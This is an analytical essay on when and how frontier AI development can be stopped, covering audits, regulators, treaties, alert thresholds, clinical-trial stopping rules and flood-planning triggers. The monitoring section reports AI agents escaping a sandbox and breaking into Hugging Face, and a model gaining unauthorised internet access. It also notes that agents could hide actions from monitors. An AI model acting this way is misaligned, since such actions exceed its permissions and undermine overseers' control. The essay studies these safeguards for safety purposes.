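| Auditors under Illinois's SB 315 | Depends on what they can demand to see | Depends on who chooses and pays them | An audit report does not stop a release by itself | Audits required from 2028 |
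| European Commission | Legal right to request documents and test models | Public body, open to political pressure | Can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU | Powers in force since August 2026 |
| Body proposed by 22 leaders | Not yet defined | Would answer to governments | None proposed | Does not exist |

Developers normally decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. They have by far the best access to the model and can act quickly, but any delay costs them money. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic built the model, wrote the threshold, surveyed its own staff and announced the result.

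Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company. In Amodei's September essay, Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. They could see how a decision develops while there is still time to change it, and they would be harder to mislead than reviewers who receive a finished report. But they may come to share the outlook of the people they work with every day. And if they depend on the company's permission, they may hesitate to risk losing it over a doubtful case. A contract could reduce both problems by letting them publish without approval and requiring the company to wait for a fixed time if they object.

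### What an audit can establish

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a possible system that is more independent. They argue that publishing more information is not enough, because companies have good reasons to keep some information secret and outsiders often need expert help to interpret the rest. They recommend that auditors examine the information in confidence and publish conclusions others can rely on, as financial auditors do. They also want audits to cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions.

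Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out that the company had deceived them in any important way. The best current practice reaches only the first level. The researchers recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and say that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. So for now, an auditor who declares that a model is below a threshold is partly repeating what the developer said.

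An audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. The researchers want each finding to state its assumptions and to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. If a company could release a model only with a valid audit, any major change would require a new audit.

Who pays the auditor also matters. A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, make people wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and set up a body that supervises auditors and can revoke their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

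The value of the Illinois audits will depend on details like these. Their main advantage over embedded evaluators is that the law requires them, so a company can't cancel them when they become inconvenient. But the audits are more than a year away, and a critical report will stop a release only if the company, a regulator or a court acts on it. The auditors required under the White House accord will start sooner, but the accord is voluntary.

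### Governments that can stop a release

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw it. It can also fine the developer.

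The default is still to release the model. A developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model, so the Commission has to notice a problem and make a case for acting. Withdrawing a model from Europe also doesn't affect its use elsewhere.

The US government stopped releases in 2026 without a system of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split access into restricted tiers after officials reached a conclusion about its capabilities. These cases show that governments can hold back a frontier model, but Fortune described an administration acting with few rules and little transparency. Developers can't prepare for an unpublished threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials judged a rival's model by the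 same standard.

### The body that 22 leaders proposed

An international institution could in principle apply one standard to everybody. In September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asked UN members to explore one that would set standards, enable verification, and bring governments together when AI systems cross thresholds. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the statement at its launch. They also want companies to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.

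They don't say what should happen if a model fails the tests they call for, or who would declare that a model had crossed a threshold. If the developer did, governments would meet only when a company chose to report itself. If the institution did, its staff would need access to unreleased models, many of them in the United States and China, which did not sign.

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites and can report a country that breaks its obligations to the UN Security Council. It can't close a reactor itself, and any of the Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a response. Inspectors who can only report are still useful if governments trust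 their findings, because governments can then move on to debating what to do.

OpenAI's leaders had asked for more three months earlier. In a June memo quoted by Gizmodo, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. A body that can call a meeting might eventually lead to that, but the 22 leaders did not propose giving it the power to slow development.

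### A treaty that would stop by default

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose the strictest default of all. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they say could take decades. People could keep using current AI systems.

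The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The ban starts at a tenth of the level that triggers the EU's stricter duties, and it would have covered some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much computing power a dangerous model needs and they think a limit that is too high would be far worse than one that is too low.

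To check compliance, the coalition would track AI chips and inspect the places that use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. In 2025 that many cost about $500,000. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 would need about two years to reach the banned level, but only a week to reach the level that needs approval. So the limit on chips would make it hard to break the ban in secret, but would do much less to stop someone from skipping the approval. The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, since these could make a dangerous model possible below the limit.

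The main objection is that the governments that would have to lead the halt show no sign of wanting one. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not exist. The treaty would require the United States and China to accept inspections and give up a race that each hopes to win. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They want a draft ready so that a treaty could be put in place sooner if leaders change their minds.

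They also concede that the halt would have serious drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and some governments might abuse the powers involved. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks control of AI by a small group of powerful states is the greater danger, could reasonably prefer a different default.

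A halt also needs a way to end. The treaty would become a permanent ban if nobody could agree that superintelligence had become safe. The draft gives most of the power over these decisions to an Executive Council that would start with only the United States and China. A public statement that the researchers cite would keep a prohibition in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. Scientists would then have to decide how broad that consensus must be, and the two governments with the most to gain from restarting would have to accept their answer.

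## Safety margins, early signs and stopping rules

Anyone with the power to stop a dangerous AI system needs enough time to act. If safeguards take six months to install, a developer that starts when its model reaches the danger threshold will finish six months late. It has to start at a lower threshold, set far enough below the first to leave time for the work.

### How far below the danger line

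The distance depends on how fast models improve and how slowly people respond. Suppose that ability doubles every 4 months, that a developer tests its best model every 3 months, and that safeguards take 6 months to install. In the worst case, the model crosses the early line the day after a test. The developer finds out 3 months later and has its safeguards ready 6 months after that. By then ability has grown for 9 months, or 9/4 doublings, which is a factor of

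2^(9/4) ≈ 4.76

The general rule is

early line = danger line ÷ 2^((test interval + lead time) ÷ doubling time)

The timing rule can set an early line by level of ability instead of by date. METR measures one kind of ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. If danger began at a time horizon of 40 hours, the early line would be at about 8.4 hours. The 40 hours are only an illustration, since nobody has shown that any particular danger starts there.

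| Ability doubles every | Tests every | Safeguards take | Factor | Early line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4.8 | 8.4 hours |
| 7 months | 3 months | 6 months | 2.4 | 16.4 hours |
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 8 | 5 hours |
| 4 months | 1 month | 6 months | 3.4 | 11.9 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 2 | 20 hours |

Saving a month on testing helps as much as saving a month on installation, but the developer in the example has more months to save on installation. The doubling time also matters a lot. A developer that assumed a doubling time of 7 months would put its early line at 16.4 hours. If ability actually doubled every 4 months, a model could get from there to 40 hours in about 5 months instead of 9.

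In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A developer may therefore be able to measure the early line at 8.4 hours but not the danger line at 40 hours, which is far outside the reliable range. At least one frontier model has already passed the early line in this example, since METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Anterola and colleagues preferred a different index for their own AI research threshold because METR's set contained only a few tasks that frontier models could not complete.

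The formula also omits test error and the time staff may need to agree on what a result means. If a test can underestimate a model by a factor of 1.5, the early line has to fall by the same factor, from 8.4 to 5.6 hours. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, divides response time into the time needed to detect a fault, evaluate it, send a signal, act on it and wait for the machine to reach a safe state. For an AI developer, evaluation may be the slowest step. If staff took two more months to agree, the factor would rise from 4.8 to 6.7 and the early line would fall from 8.4 to 5.9 hours.

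A developer willing to stop work can set its early line much higher. If it halts training and use of the model as soon as it sees a bad result, only the 3 months between tests count, and the early line rises to about 24 hours. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, after it could no longer rule out that the model was "Critical". According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), many tasks involving Astra were still on hold eleven days later, until staff could move them to more secure systems. The halt covered the time needed for the safeguards, but it did not slow competitors. A 24-hour line is also, again, beyond what METR can measure reliably.

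### Buffers in developers' frameworks

The first safety frameworks set test intervals partly by effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. In 2024 METR compared them:

| Developer | Test again after effective compute grows | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4-fold | Every 3 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6-fold, as an aim | Every 3 months of fine-tuning |
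| OpenAI | More than 2-fold | A major algorithmic breakthrough |

If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example of baseline progress, a 4-fold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the three-month rule would normally apply first. The compute rule matters when a developer starts a much larger training run, because a model can then improve a lot within weeks.

Google DeepMind designed its early tests to leave a "safety buffer" before a model reached one of its Critical Capability Levels. A model that passed these tests might reach that level before the next round of testing. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company renamed the pass mark an "alert threshold" and promised to test its most powerful models "regularly".

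The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the alert thresholds and adds a lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels for less severe risks. The company does a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external deployment, and another for any later version with meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for the model's safety. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold.

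Stelling and colleagues scored an earlier version of this approach 10% for how often it required tests. They objected that Google DeepMind did not state the size of its buffer. They also argued that a developer should not wait to notice a jump before testing, because the jump may already be too large for its safeguards. The company still does not state the buffer's size, but it now checks for major changes when it finishes a round of post-training, which partly answers the second objection.

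Staff may also raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if they judge that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is reasonable if they had set the threshold too low, but it also lets a company avoid responding to an alert. Outsiders could tell these cases apart more easily if the company published the old and new thresholds, with the test interval and lead time used to set each.

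METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers behind the leaders, includes more than one safety margin. A developer first runs cheap tests with pass marks well below the scores of human experts. Once a model reaches one of these marks, the developer evaluates it thoroughly, and does so again after every 4-fold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Before any further scale-up, the developer must argue that the larger model won't cross a danger line without the necessary safeguards, and an outside party must approve the argument. METR left the pass marks for each developer to fill in, so the template doesn't set the size of the margins.

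*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a hypothetical government-led AGI project leave a significant buffer between the AI abilities that staff must report and those that force a pause. This buffer would also weaken the incentive not to declare that a threshold has been crossed, an incentive Anthropic tried to reduce in its own policy.

### Interim looks in clinical trials

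Medical researchers have long experience with stopping trials before the evidence is complete. If they wait for the planned end, patients may take a harmful drug for years, but if they check often and stop at the first bad sign, they will sometimes abandon a good drug because of a chance result.

Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 5% of the time. That figure assumes a single look at the data. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated that researchers who take five evenly spaced looks and stop at the first significant difference will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time. The rate would be 23% if each look used only new data, but every look includes the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree.

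O'Brien and Fleming proposed a correction for checking trial data repeatedly in *A Multiple Testing Procedure for Clinical Trials* (1979). Researchers require very strong evidence at the first look and less at each later one, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

The same method could apply to a chatbot. Suppose a company gives a new version to a million randomly chosen users and leaves another million on the old one. During the trial, 10,000 people on the old version have a mental health crisis, and the new version causes 500 more. The table gives the difference between the groups as a multiple of the typical difference chance would produce.

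| Look | Share of the trial completed | O'Brien–Fleming limit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 2.21 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 3.12 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 3.49 |

On average, the result passes the limit at the third look, and stopping there prevents about 200 of the 500 extra crises. With the ordinary 5% limit of 1.96 at every look, the company would typically stop at the second look and prevent 300. The stricter limit lowers the false alarm rate but allows about 100 more crises.

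Researchers can reduce that drawback by accepting weaker evidence for harm than for benefit. They did this in the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial in which 16,608 women took either a combination of hormones or a placebo. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports that the trial stopped after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. The results for breast cancer had passed the limit for harm, and the overall risks exceeded the benefits.

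The trial's data and safety monitoring board recommended the stop. Such a board is made up of outside experts who can compare the groups while the trial is running. The sponsor and the doctors treating the patients normally can't, which keeps the early results from influencing how they run the trial. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but it would have to overrule the board to continue.

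### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system wider access in steps and can stop between them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in sandboxes (closed computing environments). Employees then use it for practical work, and finally the company offers it to outsiders. The model needs a safety review each time before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI admits that its requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

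A developer could use several parts of a clinical trial in this process. Before the first user gets access, it could write down how many times it will check the data and what result would stop the release. It could also keep a random group of users on the old version for comparison and give the data to an independent board. OpenAI has a looser arrangement, in which its internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

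But a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may update its model every few weeks, and each update makes the earlier data less informative. Patients in a drug trial also agree to take part and bear most of the risk themselves. If criminals use a chatbot to attack a hospital, the victims may be people who never used it, so comparing users of the old and new versions won't reveal the harm.

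The statistics also require enough events to count. A company can stop a release after 300 extra crises and prevent the next 200, but it can't wait for a second engineered pandemic to learn whether its release contributed to the first. For rare catastrophes, staged release helps mainly by giving testers and monitors time to find a dangerous ability before many people have access to it.

### Signposts and triggers in flood planning

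Flood planners don't know how fast the sea will rise, so they can't be sure when they will need a new barrier. If they build too early, they may waste money on the wrong design, but a barrier can take decades to plan and build, so they will be too late if they wait for a flood.

Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a method for planning when to move from one measure to the next in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways*. Planners list the possible measures and work out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough. For example, a dike might cope with a sea-level rise of up to 50 cm, whenever that comes. They then map which measures could follow each one. Finally, they choose signposts to monitor and triggers, the signpost values at which work on the next measure must begin.

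A trigger has to allow for lead time. If the water rises by 1 cm a year and a new barrier takes 30 years to build, work must begin when the water is still 30 cm below the level that the old defences can handle. Planners subtract a fixed height because the sea in this example rises steadily, but AI ability grows by doubling, so developers have to divide the limit by a factor instead.

Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen argue in *Designing a Monitoring System to Detect Signals to Adapt to Uncertain Climate Change* (2018) that planners should choose signposts they can measure reliably and that give a signal in time. The signal also needs to convince the people who have to act. Extreme floods make poor signposts because they are so rare that a change in their frequency may take decades to detect.

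London uses this kind of approach for flood defence. The UK Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 Plan* (2012) relies on indicators such as sea level, the condition of the defences and how often the Thames Barrier closes. The agency reviews the plan every ten years and can change the dates for later measures. After the first full review, it moved the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It intends to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier for the long term, so that the new defences can be working by 2070.

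One bad year would not have justified such a change. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, far more than usual, largely because heavy rain had swollen the river. An agency that looked only at closures might have mistaken a wet winter for rapid sea-level rise. Looking at several indicators makes that mistake less likely.

A regulator could plan for AI in the same way. For cyberattacks, it might require monitoring now, restrict access once a model sometimes completes a simulated network attack, and require more secure facilities once models do so against better-defended networks. It would start preparing each measure early enough to have it ready. If it misjudged when a dangerous ability would appear, it would then have to change when the next measure began, but not discard the whole plan.

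The comparison is limited because engineers know roughly how high the water must be to flow over a wall, while AI developers often don't know at what point a system becomes dangerous. Thames planners also have 30 years between the decision and the new barrier. If AI ability doubled every 4 months, a regulator that reviewed its plan only every ten years would miss about 30 doublings between reviews.

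### What false alarms cost

An earlier cutoff gives more protection, but it also stops more harmless systems. Suppose 2 of every 100 models are dangerous. One alarm catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A more sensitive alarm catches 99% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 30% of safe ones.

| | First alarm | Sensitive alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, per 100 tested | 1.8 | 1.98 |
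| Dangerous models missed | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| False alarms | 9.8 | 29.4 |

The sensitive alarm produces 19.6 more false alarms and catches 0.18 more dangerous models, or about 109 extra false alarms for each additional dangerous model caught. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI's halt in September lasted 11 days. If every alarm led to a pause of that length, catching one more dangerous model would mean about 1,200 days of unnecessary pauses. That much delay would be easy to justify for preventing a catastrophe, but wildly excessive for preventing rude chatbot replies.

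Some of the diners who died in the Woolworths fire had heard the alarm, so a working alarm isn't always enough. False alarms can also make people slower to respond to real ones. If they led staff to dismiss a tenth of the genuine alarms, the sensitive system would catch only 89% of dangerous models (0.99 × 0.9), slightly fewer than the first system.

A developer can reduce these drawbacks by keeping the first response small and saving long pauses for alarms that still seem justified after further checks. OpenAI's rule for its monitoring system works roughly this way. Automated detectors monitor a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a probable violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the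 alarm is false.

The default is therefore to stop, but a mistaken stop may last only hours. The same Chinese news report describes a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI says monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

OpenAI replayed the July attack on Hugging Face to test the system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken another 30 minutes to respond, they would have had more than a day left before the break-in.

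The replay is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what had happened when it expanded the system. Agents that knew about the monitors might also hide their actions better. The September incident was a more realistic test. The system flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Neither case shows how many false alarms staff handle.

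### If ability jumps

The margin formula assumes that ability grows at a fairly steady rate. If a model improved enough between two tests, it could cross both the early line and the danger line before the second test, even if the developer had carefully calculated the distance between them.

Progress has sometimes been much faster than the trend. Anterola and colleagues compared Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, on an index that combines many benchmarks. The score rose at 2.66 times the rate of an earlier period. At that pace, a margin meant to last 9 months would last about 3.4 months. A developer that tested every 3 months might have only 12 days left to install safeguards that take 6 months. The estimate is rough because the researchers read the scores off a chart and the comparison covers only a few months.

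A developer could respond by assuming faster growth. If it plans for a doubling time of 2 months instead of 4, the factor rises from 4.8 to about 23, and the early threshold for a danger that begins at 40 hours falls to under two hours. A threshold that low would stop many harmless models, and a large enough jump in capability would still get past it.

The developer may also not know which ability to look for. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a limit that doesn't depend on naming the ability first. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, so lower scores are better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures:

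| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 could reason usefully step by step |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | More new abilities, which OpenAI can't yet identify |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.99 to 0.7 means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next fragment rises from 37% to 50%. The change in score is modest, but Pachocki said nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He wants developers to agree on a score they won't go beyond until they can monitor AI behaviour better. This would leave a margin around abilities that no test yet covers.

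Mint's *Explained* lists several problems that Pachocki acknowledged. Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving this score, so a model could become dangerous without approaching the limit. Developers use different test data, which makes their scores hard to compare. The lowest possible score is also unknown. As models get closer to it, a smaller improvement in the score will mean a larger leap in intelligence, so a fixed safety margin would give less and less protection. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not propose a specific first limit or a date for agreeing on one.

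Smaller steps also make large surprises less likely. If a developer tests a model several times during training and continues only after reading the results, a dangerous ability has less time to grow unnoticed. METR's template applies this idea by requiring approval for each scale-up. However, a half-trained model may not show abilities that emerge later in training.

Protection against the fastest jumps has to be in place before they happen. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* explains that some failures at the Large Hadron Collider happen too fast for any system to detect them and respond. Engineers therefore install blocks of material beforehand to absorb a stray beam. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access for a similar reason. A model that suddenly becomes good at hacking during training is then already cut off from the live internet, even if no test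 has yet revealed the ability.

The jump objection is therefore strongest against a developer that waits for a sign before it starts building safeguards. Permanent barriers avoid that problem, but they slow down work on harmless models too, and they can have flaws, such as the configuration error behind OpenAI's September incident.
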